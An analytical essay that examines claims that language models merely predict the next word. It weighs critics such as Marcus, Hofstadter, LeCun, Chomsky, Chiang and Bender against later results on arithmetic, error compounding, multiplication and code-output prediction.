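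He limited the claim to systems like GPT-3. Networks that also see, hear and act in the world might eventually form flexible concepts and recognize absurd questions, he wrote. His estimate of "at least decades" referred to consciousness, and he asked readers not to hold him to it. (A LessWrong post, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, discusses his later views.)

Hofstadter's questions are clever because nobody can answer them from memory. But each has a false premise, and GPT-3's replies show only that it answered without challenging the premise. Asked how many parts a violin will break into if a jelly bean falls on it, GPT-3 said four. Testing whether it had the relevant knowledge would also require asking whether a jelly bean can break a violin, and Hofstadter's published examples include no such question. One of his questions does have a real answer. He asked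 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked through the tunnel in 11 hours.

### Knowledge that sentences leave out

In *AI and the limits of language*, published in Noema on 23 August 2022, Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, relied more on a theory of knowledge than on the mistakes models make. They rejected the old idea that everything people know could be written down in sentences. They argued that language is good at naming objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at conveying irregular shapes, the way things move, or how to surf a wave. People pick up such knowledge by looking and doing, and they depend on it when they read. For example, "The box was in the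 pen" makes sense only to someone who knows that a playpen can hold a box and a writing pen cannot.

Browning and LeCun credit language models with more understanding than Marcus, Davis or Hofstadter do. They write that training on prediction brings "some genuine understanding", because a system that must regularly guess the next words in an explanation of a joke or the answer to a logic puzzle has to learn something about jokes and puzzles. But they compare this understanding to that of a student who has picked up a professor's jargon, and they predict that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

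In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun had given a more specific example. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it was. He also described what a world model does. He could not predict the interviewer's next word, but he knew that the man was not about to vanish and reappear three metres down the hall.

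The table example is definite enough to be a good test. It assumes that nobody has written the rule down and that a model cannot learn an unwritten rule. The first assumption may be roughly true, but the second is doubtful because people constantly write about the rule's consequences, such as glasses sliding off a tray when a waiter stumbles, or boxes toppling over in a removal van when it brakes. A network might learn the rule from thousands of such passages, just as children learn the grammar of their language without hearing anyone state it.

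Some other examples in the Noema essay do not fit its theory well. Browning and LeCun say that a language model can explain how to do long division without being able to do it. That was a fair criticism of the models of 2022, but long division consists of writing digits in the right places, so the models probably didn't fail at it because they lacked experience with physical objects. Browning and LeCun also complain that the models remember only about a paragraph of a conversation, but engineers could lengthen that memory without giving the models senses or a body.

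### Explanation and impossibility

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (New York Times, 8 March 2023), the linguist Noam Chomsky and his co-writers Roberts and Watumull write that the deepest flaw of programs like ChatGPT is that they cannot say what is not the case, or what could and could not be the case.

They illustrate this with an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that gravity caused the fall and that the apple would have stayed where it was without gravity. They write that explaining in this way "is thinking". In their view, machine learning stops at description and prediction, so its predictions "will always be superficial and dubious".

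Their main argument for this is that the programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, whereas universal grammar limits children to languages of certain kinds. An impossible language might, for example, form questions by reversing the order of all the words. In the same way, they say, a program can learn that the earth is flat and also that it is round.

The word "possible" has two senses in this argument. A humanly possible language is one a child could acquire, while a possible event is one the laws of nature allow. A system with no built-in preference for human languages could still learn from text that dropped apples fall. People also learn ciphers and invented grammars that no child would acquire naturally, and they still understand physics. Whether language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well is a separate question,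 which researchers can test by training the same network on each.

The article makes one specific prediction, about the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people cannot reason with John. Chomsky and his co-authors write that a program may well take it to mean that John is so stubborn that he will not talk to someone or other. The program would be following the pattern of "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence does mean that he ate something. They expect this mistake because the programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. But most English speakers understand the sentence without being able to explain those rules either, and the article itself says that children develop grammar unconsciously. The article does not report asking ChatGPT what the sentence means.

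The article prints only one exchange with ChatGPT, in which Watumull asked whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there. ChatGPT summarized the arguments on each side and declined to take a position. The article calls this the work of "a kind of super-autocomplete", but it also says that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what ChatGPT could say on controversial subjects. Its refusal to take a position is therefore poor evidence about what a model can learn from predicting text.

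The table sets out what would count against each claim.

| Authors and date | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | GPT-3 learns correlations between words and infers nothing about the world | Reliable answers to new everyday problems, across different wordings |
| Hofstadter, June 2022 | GPT-3 has no concepts, only absorbed text | A text-trained model that rejects absurd questions without a warning and still answers odd but sensible ones |
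| Browning and LeCun, August 2022 | Training on language alone gives only shallow understanding | A model trained only on text that matches people at reasoning about objects and movement |
| Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023 | The programs cannot explain, or tell the possible from the impossible | Correct explanations of new cases, including what would have happened otherwise |

### What a wrong answer proves

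Marcus and Davis knew that a different prompt could get GPT-3 to answer correctly, and they published an example in MIT Technology Review. In the new prompt, they wrote that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, repeated the juice story, and offered two answers, "This is a dangerous mixture" and "This is a safe mixture". GPT-3 correctly chose the second.

An optimistic reading is that GPT-3 had the relevant information about grape juice all along but failed to use it because of the story. A single correct choice between two options is weak evidence for this, since guessing would be right half the time. The obvious check is to replace grape juice with bleach in the same multiple-choice prompt and see whether the answer changes. If a model sorts many safe and dangerous mixtures correctly under one wording, it has the information, even if it fails to use it under another.

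Marcus and Davis reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Only someone who already knows the answer can keep rewriting the prompt until GPT-3 gets it right. This is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3 for advice, but it does not support the claim that the model has learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". A student who gives the right answer only when the teacher asks in a certain way is unreliable but has still learned something.

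In Marcus and Davis's log, GPT-3's success could depend on the temperature setting as well as the wording. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7, which makes the output more random. At zero, GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half. At 0.7, it said that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis scored as a success. The article printed only the first answer. In the log's sections on biological, physical, temporal and spatial reasoning, 38 prompts ran at both settings, and GPT-3 succeeded at one setting and failed at the other on 14 of them. In 12 of those 14 cases, the failure came at 0.7, so random sampling may explain some of them.

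GPT-3 failed more consistently on other prompts. Four asked what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse, and it got all four wrong at both settings. For a solar eclipse, for example, it described her looking towards the earth and seeing the moon block the sun, although she was standing on the moon. Many people would find these questions hard, but eight failures on closely related problems are much better evidence that something was missing than its one strange completion about grape juice.

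The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* makes the optimists' case that a tester can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but can't prove that it doesn't, since a slightly different prompt may work much better. This overstates how much successes show and understates how much failures show. For example, when one prompt described a photograph of several artists together and gave Gustav Klimt's death as 1918 and Andy Warhol's birth as 1928, GPT-3 correctly concluded that the photograph was a fake, but Marcus and Davis warn that this does not show that it compared the dates. No number of failures strictly proves that a model lacks an ability, but if a wide range of fair prompts all fail, the lack of that ability becomes the best explanation.

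The same post tested a way to get GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions like Hofstadter's. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had added an introduction to the prompt that told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and gave a couple of examples. With a longer version of this prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It rejected "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" and correctly answered the same question about a cow. So GPT-3's tendency to answer Hofstadter's questions as if they made sense was at least partly an effect of the prompt.

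GPT-3 also made mistakes in that test. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both "how" questions among the examples were nonsense. It rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" after an example about jumping from Hawaii on rainbows, and it said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. These look like the errors of a system that relies heavily on which words occur together, as Marcus and Davis had claimed.

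Davis (2022) ran a stricter version soon after Hofstadter's essay appeared. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, so he allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for sensible questions that the model could not answer. GPT-3 made some good distinctions. It answered "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but responded to a question about Amos's pet lobster by telling Davis to be real. It also answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded from this small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

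One commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* defended Hofstadter by arguing that the new prompt makes the task far easier. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is nonsense when nobody has given a warning, and one in three when somebody has. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a reader must raise the odds to 4 to 1. The evidence in the question then has to favour nonsense by a factor of

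4 ÷ (1/9,999) ≈ 40,000 without a warning

4 ÷ (1/2) = 8 with a warning

Someone who knows what bridges and countries are needs no warning, because they have overwhelming evidence that nobody carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A factor of eight could come from a superficial cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence. This is why success with a warning does not fully answer Hofstadter, even though the figures are guesses. The fair test is to ask such questions without a warning, and according to the same discussion, ChatGPT passed it on Hofstadter's examples.

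Another commenter suggested a different reason for GPT-3's poor showing. If Hofstadter and Bender asked all their questions in one session, each silly answer became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing, which made another silly answer more likely. For example, after an answer that gave a date for the bridge's trip across Egypt, a date for Egypt's trip across the bridge would fit the text.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email discussion in which Marcus, Davis, Hofstadter and the psychologist Steven Pinker were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Both groups could point to real outputs. The blunders show that GPT-3 was unreliable, and some, like the eclipse answers, suggest that it lacked a usable model of the situation.

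One model's wrong answers are not enough to show that every later language model will have the same defect. For that, a critic needs a reason why more text or a larger network would not help. Marcus and Davis could cite a trend, since GPT-3 made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-2, but it covered only two models. Browning and LeCun argued that the missing knowledge is not in text at all, and Chomsky and his co-authors argued that a system built for prediction does not produce explanations. Both arguments rest on claims about what a network can learn from predicting words, and one model's wrong answers are not enough to establish those claims either.

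## Whether predicting the next word limits what a model can learn

"Autocomplete" also suggests an argument based on how a base model is trained and how it writes, without relying on examples of silly answers. Training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true, and the model then writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens. Suppose someone asks whether 3,599 is prime (it is not, since 59 × 61 = 3,599) and the model samples "Yes" as its first word. It now has to continue a text that opens with a wrong answer, and people who write "Yes" usually go on to justify it.

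If predicting the next word does limit what a model can learn, a larger network or more text will not remove that limit, because neither changes the training task or how the model generates text.

### Errors that add up

LeCun put the point about writing one token at a time into a formula. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, trace it to his slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, one of which had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

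Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then fine with probability 1 − e. If tokens go wrong independently of each other, the first two are both fine with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and for n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a per-token error rate e of 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Training can lower e, but that only delays the decline. At e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concludes that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign".

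The formula also assumes that the model never corrects an error. If it corrects 99% of its errors later in the text, only one token in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and a 1,000-token text has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. That chance still falls exponentially with length, but a hundred times more slowly.

The share of texts that are on track levels off if every error remains repairable. Let s be that share, e the chance that a text on track goes wrong at the next token, and r the chance that a text that has gone wrong gets back on track at the next token. Errors and repairs balance when e × s = r × (1 − s), which gives s = r / (r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, about 95% of texts are on track however long they get.

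| Assumption, with e = 0.01 | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 99% of errors repaired, the rest permanent | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| A 20% chance of repair at every token | 95% | 95% | 95% |

### Which assumption fails

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it fits real systems, particularly those that work with a checker such as Lean and can go back when the checker rejects a step. Miranda proposes the comparison but reports no results. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. He still repeated his conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

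Errors are indeed not independent, but for some models this supports LeCun's argument, because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and his colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge and no plan. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and his colleagues suggest that this effect comes from training on prediction, since the most plausible continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

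The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their post-training rewarded right answers, or because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so that they approached each turn afresh. Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, could not manage four additions, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%. Under LeCun's formula, that result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

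Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the shape of the curve directly. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models.) They gave three reasoning models about 200,000 prompts across eight mechanical tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, and found that the formula with independent errors fitted poorly. In their own model, small internal inaccuracies pile up over a long text and cause a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case, where errors can go in two directions, the accuracy for a task of length c is

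accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where r now stands for a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is practically 100% at length 10, about 63% at 100 and about 1% at 1,000. So it stays flat at first and then falls, but more slowly than an exponential. The curve matched most of the data, though it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have switched methods between lengths.

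Raju and Netrapalli also offer a reason for the flat part. At every step the model has to choose one token from a fixed set, which rounds off small internal errors before they can grow. If they are right, choosing one token at a time, the supposed weakness in the autocomplete argument, helps keep short calculations exact.

The assumption that errors are permanent has failed most clearly. A token stays in the text, but a model can use later tokens to correct it. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gives an example of a model that stops halfway through an equation, remarks that something is off and goes back over its steps. The developers had rewarded it mainly for correct final answers and had not shown it how to do this. Agents that finish long programming tasks depend on the same ability, and they use error messages to find what to repair.

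Many slips also do no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and they argue that these few determine whether a long answer is coherent. If only errors in those tokens do damage, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 91% chance of avoiding damage. At 1,000 tokens the chance falls to 40%, so the decline is still exponential unless the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they have not measured it.

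LeCun was right that length is a danger. The reasoning models that Raju and Netrapalli tested all eventually failed on long enough tasks, even when the prompt included the algorithm. But the formula does not show that the danger grows at one fixed rate in every kind of text, or that only a different kind of model can reduce it.

### Multiplying long numbers

LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) as support. The paper studies tasks that require many small steps in the right order, including multiplication. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer.

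Too little training was an obvious explanation, so the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on and failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions that showed every intermediate step gave the same result. The researchers also kept training long after the scores had levelled off, because networks sometimes learn a general rule only late in training. The extra training cost about $90,000 and did not help.

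Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen, "without necessarily developing systematic problem-solving skills". The calculations GPT-3 got right had more of their parts in the training data than the ones it got wrong. When GPT-3 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size outside the training data, 82% of its correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one mistake, which is good evidence that the steps were not producing the answers.

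They also proved that, under certain assumptions, errors must grow with the number of steps. Their proof for repeated steps includes repair, and its limit on long-run success has the same form as r / (r + e) above. But the only repair they count is when a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to the right answer, which they reasonably take to be rare. The proof leaves out the repairs a model makes by checking its own work.

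Later experiments separated what a network can compute from what a given training text leads it to learn. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two very small networks of the same design to multiply four-digit numbers. Counting places from the right, starting at zero, digit k of the product is the last digit of

(sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from the previous place

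The thousands digit therefore needs four small products, plus a carry that depends on six more. One network, trained only on problems and their answers, learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle, and it got under 1% of the problems right. A larger network did no better.

The other network was first trained on the working as well as the problem and the answer, for example 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then deleted the working bit by bit until only the problem and the answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy, and the researchers found a procedure inside it. Early layers computed products of pairs of digits and stored them, and later layers retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

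Both networks were trained to predict the next token and ended up answering without visible working. Only the training text differed. Next-token prediction therefore did not prevent a network from learning a procedure for multiplying, but the network trained on answers alone did not learn one, which partly supports Dziri and her co-authors. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) reports that the same technique worked on GPT-2 Small, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. The network got between 95% and 100% of products right at each of four problem sizes without writing any steps, and 100% when it wrote them out.

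Those networks were trained and tested on numbers of the same sizes. Standard transformers still score near zero on numbers longer than any in training, according to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), which attributes the failure to the way the digits are laid out. This part of the 2023 result has held up for networks trained in the ordinary way on a single task.

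Large models multiply far better when they can write out their work. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight large models, including GPT-5, on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models did very poorly at multiplication with little or no reasoning, and improved only when they could reason at length. The instructions forbade calculators, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether models running on the servers of companies such as OpenAI used them, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Across the models tested, hard calculations took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens each. That is very inefficient, but if each token had anything like a 1% chance of introducing an error the model could not correct, answers that long would almost never be right.

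When small models multiply without writing out the steps, their mistakes still follow patterns. In *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), five small models got between 25% and 61% of products right on problems of up to three by four digits. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that in an older series of Qwen models, the small ones did best on products that appear in ordinary text, while the large ones made the kind of error people make in long multiplication, such as missing by exactly 10 or 20. So "pattern matching" and "following an algorithm" may be two ends of a scale, with a given model somewhere between them.

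### A blurry copy of the web

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known argument that prediction yields only an imitation of knowledge. His New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 9 February 2023) begins with a photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan that gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and on the copy all three rooms measured 14.13. The errors were dangerous because the wrong numbers were printed sharply. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking patches of an image only once. This is a form of lossy compression, which permanently discards information.

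Chiang compares ChatGPT to a lossy copy of the text on the web, which keeps the gist, loses the exact words, and fills the gaps with something plausible. This explains hallucinations, since a program that has discarded 99% of the original has to make up a lot. It also explains why people credit ChatGPT with understanding, because it paraphrases like a student who has grasped the material instead of quoting web pages word for word like a search engine.

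Chiang predicted in the essay that OpenAI would make "every effort" to keep text by ChatGPT and other language models out of GPT-4's training data, because copying a copy makes it worse. If OpenAI did so, he wrote, it would unintentionally confirm the analogy between language models and lossy compression. The analogy would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input, though he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

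GPT-4 was a poor test. OpenAI published almost nothing about its training data, and said the model finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so there was no need to filter out ChatGPT's text. OpenAI also said, when it announced ChatGPT, that the people who wrote ChatGPT's example conversations had model-written suggestions to work from.

Language models deteriorate when they are repeatedly trained on model output that nobody has checked. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in Nature in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

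In 2025, developers deliberately trained models on selected model-written text. DeepSeek had a model write solutions to problems, kept the good ones, and trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them such solutions. The smaller models improved greatly at mathematics. Moonshot had a model reword factual passages for training its Kimi K2 model. In Moonshot's test, a model trained on ten different rewordings of a text scored about 29% on a factual quiz, compared with about 24% for a model trained ten times on the original. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, January 2026) described training on a model's own ranked or checked solutions as what set the new generation of models apart.

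That meets Chiang's condition for text that developers can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, but not for unchecked text. Shumailov's jackrabbits are what one would expect there from Chiang's analogy. A program that checks an answer adds information that the model's text did not contain, which a photocopier cannot do because it cannot compare its copies with the building.

### What good prediction requires

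Chiang's essay also presents the opposing case, through the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who offers a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing anything. Suppose a file holds a million worked sums. The best way to shrink it is probably to find the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which can rebuild every sum in the file and do new ones. In the same way, a program that encoded some physics could leave out much of what Wikipedia's physics pages say.

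Prediction and compression are closely related. If a model gives a token probability p, a coding program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.2 takes about 2.3. Apart from the units, this is the loss that training reduces, so a model that predicts a text better lets the program store it in a smaller file without losing any information.

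Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, whose text breaks off on the last page just before the detective names the criminal. To predict the next word well, he argued, a reader must have followed the clues. In an interview the same month, Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

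This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that predicting words can only ever require knowledge of words, but it is weaker evidence about what training achieves. The culprit's name is one token in a novel of perhaps 100,000. Raising its probability from 12.5% to 90% lowers the average loss over the book by about 0.00002, and a model could achieve part of that reduction by learning that the culprit is seldom the obvious suspect. A model may learn only that simpler cue, much as the small network never learned the middle digits. But training text contains countless places where one inference determines the next word, and the small gains from them add up.

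Chiang answered Hutter that GPT-3 had not worked out the rules of arithmetic. It could add two-digit numbers but got only 10% of five-digit sums right, apparently because it failed to carry the 1, although the web is full of explanations of carrying. That was a fair criticism of GPT-3, a model from 2020. It is weaker evidence about what prediction can ever teach, because of a problem that Samuel Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, had described in 2021.

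In a paper now titled *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman argued that researchers who wanted to resist hype had begun to mislead people by understating what models could do. His main example was a 2017 experiment in which adding one distracting sentence to a passage made reading-comprehension systems fail. Papers kept citing the result as true of current systems after newer models had become much harder to fool. Bowman thought this would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms such as biased software, and leave people less prepared for systems that worked better than they had heard. Claims that models are weak therefore need as much evidence as claims that they are strong, and should include the model's name and date.

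In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language processing. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing and 49% not. The 49% were rejecting a weak claim, since it requires only that some possible model could understand in some sense. When the question allowed the model to learn from images and other sensory data as well, agreement rose to 67%. Many of the sceptics therefore objected to training on text alone, as Bender and Koller had, and not to prediction itself.

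### The training task and the mechanism it produces

"It only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to how a model makes its predictions. A training task determines what counts as success but not how a network achieves it, as the difference between Bai's two networks shows. A model that writes one token at a time can still take later words into account when computing each token, and researchers have seen such planning inside models.

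Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that learning by prediction has succeeded, and points to a research programme that goes back to small networks of 1990. He judges success by whether a model uses language well, which a five-year-old does without being able to explain any grammar. He notes that base models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical, although the probabilities they assign do distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In preliminary tests, models could separate grammar from meaning after further training on a small set of instructions and answers that contained no judgments about grammar. That suggests the base model had already learned most of what it needed and that post-training made that knowledge usable.

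Post-training can also change the task. Training on worked solutions by people is still prediction, only on better text, but training on human ratings or checked answers has a different goal. Kempt and Lavie explain that to use ratings on a large scale, developers train a second network to imitate people's rankings and use it to score the model's answers.

In ordinary training, if a writer mistakenly put 418 as the answer to 17 × 24, the model is trained to predict 418. When a program checks the answers, the model makes its own attempts and training favours those that end in 408, whatever came before. People rarely leave "wait, that's wrong" in a calculation they publish, so a base model is unlikely to write it. Training with a checker can make the sentence more common if writing it helps the model reach 408.

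The complaint that training rewards plausible text over true text does not apply to training on checked answers. It still applies in part to training on human rankings, since people can prefer a convincing falsehood, and to everything a base model learned before post-training.

Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but should be dropped for reasoning models. The programmer who blogs as antirez has no patience with people who use that distinction to explain why they changed their minds. He writes that reasoning models have the same architecture as before and still produce their reasoning token by token. He is right, which is awkward for anyone who derived the limits of language models from their architecture or from writing one token at a time. A critic who derived the limits from the goal of imitating human text has a more defensible position, because developers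 did change that goal.

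## Tests of the predictions about arithmetic, running code and everyday reasoning

Some critics made predictions about specific tasks, which anyone can try on a newer model. The results contradicted their predictions most clearly in arithmetic. The results are harder to interpret when a question has no single right answer or may have appeared in the model's training data.

### "Three plus five equals"

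In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave the words "Three plus five equals" to a mid-sized, 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It continued them with "seven", "six", "ten", "five" and a stretch of dialogue. They argued that the sum was beyond any model trained only to predict text.

The first contrary result came out in May 2020, some weeks before their own paper. GPT-3 was then a base model, so the prediction covered it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes a test with 2,000 random problems for each type of sum, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", after some worked examples. Only the exact answer counted. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit additions and just under 10% of five-digit additions. With a single worked example, it still got 99.6% of two-digit additions right.

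Bender and Koller might object to the worked examples, since they allow in their paper that a cue such as "tl;dr", which people use to make a model summarize, may carry a signal beyond pure form. But most of the largest GPT-3 model's ability must have come from its training. A few solved sums mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, and the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, had the same kind of examples and got two-digit sums right only half the time.

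Memory cannot explain the scores either. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that got 80% of such sums right from memory would have to know about 800,000 of them. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. They searched only for sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus", so they would have missed sums set out in columns. But for memory to explain a score of 80%, the data would have to contain about 1,600 of the additions, roughly a hundred times as many as they found. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall.

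GPT-3 had not learned a general method for arithmetic. It solved only 21% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5), which take two steps with small numbers. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' accuracy closely follows how often the numbers appear in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, which people like to type, but did poorly on most other eight-digit numbers.

Later base models, which have had no post-training, do simple sums almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four of them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and they scored from 98.5% to 100% on simple addition. Models that answer at once still make mistakes with longer numbers. In the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, which used numbers of up to 15 digits, GPT-5 got 77% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98% when it reasoned at length.

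Bender and Koller described GPT-2 correctly, but they were wrong to predict that the same would be true of "any pure LM", because it wasn't true of the next model.

### The bear and the sticks

The other test that Bender and Koller printed was the plea for help against a bear. In one of GPT-2's five replies, the survivalist told Robinson to place the sticks over his head, after which his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. Another reply began "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news report about wildlife officers. A third had Robinson strap the sticks to his chest and run. The advice was "Just hug it and die" when they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee.

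Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words appear near "bear" and "sticks", but not what the words mean. Its replies fit that description, but they also became incoherent within a sentence or two, as its answers to arithmetic problems did, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from not understanding the words and how much from general trouble staying coherent.

Today's chatbots stay on the subject when asked about a bear attack and give usable advice, such as to make noise, look large and back away without running. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because park services, campers and novelists have written a great deal about bears, and a model trained on the web, unlike the octopus, can repeat much of what they wrote.

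A closer test would use an emergency that nobody has written about, with an odd collection of objects to hand, and someone would have to judge whether the model's plan could work. The chatbots do show that training on text can be enough for useful advice in a common emergency. Bender and Koller were right that GPT-2's answers were no help to A, but readers who took their remark as a forecast for text-trained models in general were misled.

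### Predicting what a program will do

Bender and Koller's Java example is easier to score because a program's output is either right or wrong. Researchers give a model a short program and an input, and ask it for the output without letting it run any code.

An early result favoured Bender and Koller. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), a model with 137 billion parameters predicted the output of short Python programs correctly 16% of the time. Given an English description instead of the code, it scored 18%. With two sample inputs and outputs and no code, it scored 27%, and adding the code raised this only to 29%. The model evidently guessed from the samples and made little use of the code. Its developers wrote that predicting outputs seemed a prerequisite for claiming that a model "understands" the programs it writes.

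The best-known test of this kind is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024). They had Code Llama, an open model from Meta, write about 100,000 small Python functions, filtered out the difficult ones and kept 800. A good programmer should be able to work out each one in about a minute without taking notes.

One function removes every "a" from the end of a text and then every "e" from the end of what is left. The input "xxxxaaee" ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing and the second removes both "e"s, leaving "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the steps came in the opposite order.

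GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and about 81% when it wrote out the steps. Even with the steps, it failed 54 of the 800 problems on all ten attempts. In one of these problems, the function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1,000 and "Not found" for everything else. It also has a redundant check that excludes 6,174. For 6,173, GPT-4 kept answering "Half Life", while weaker models sometimes gave the correct answer, "Not found".

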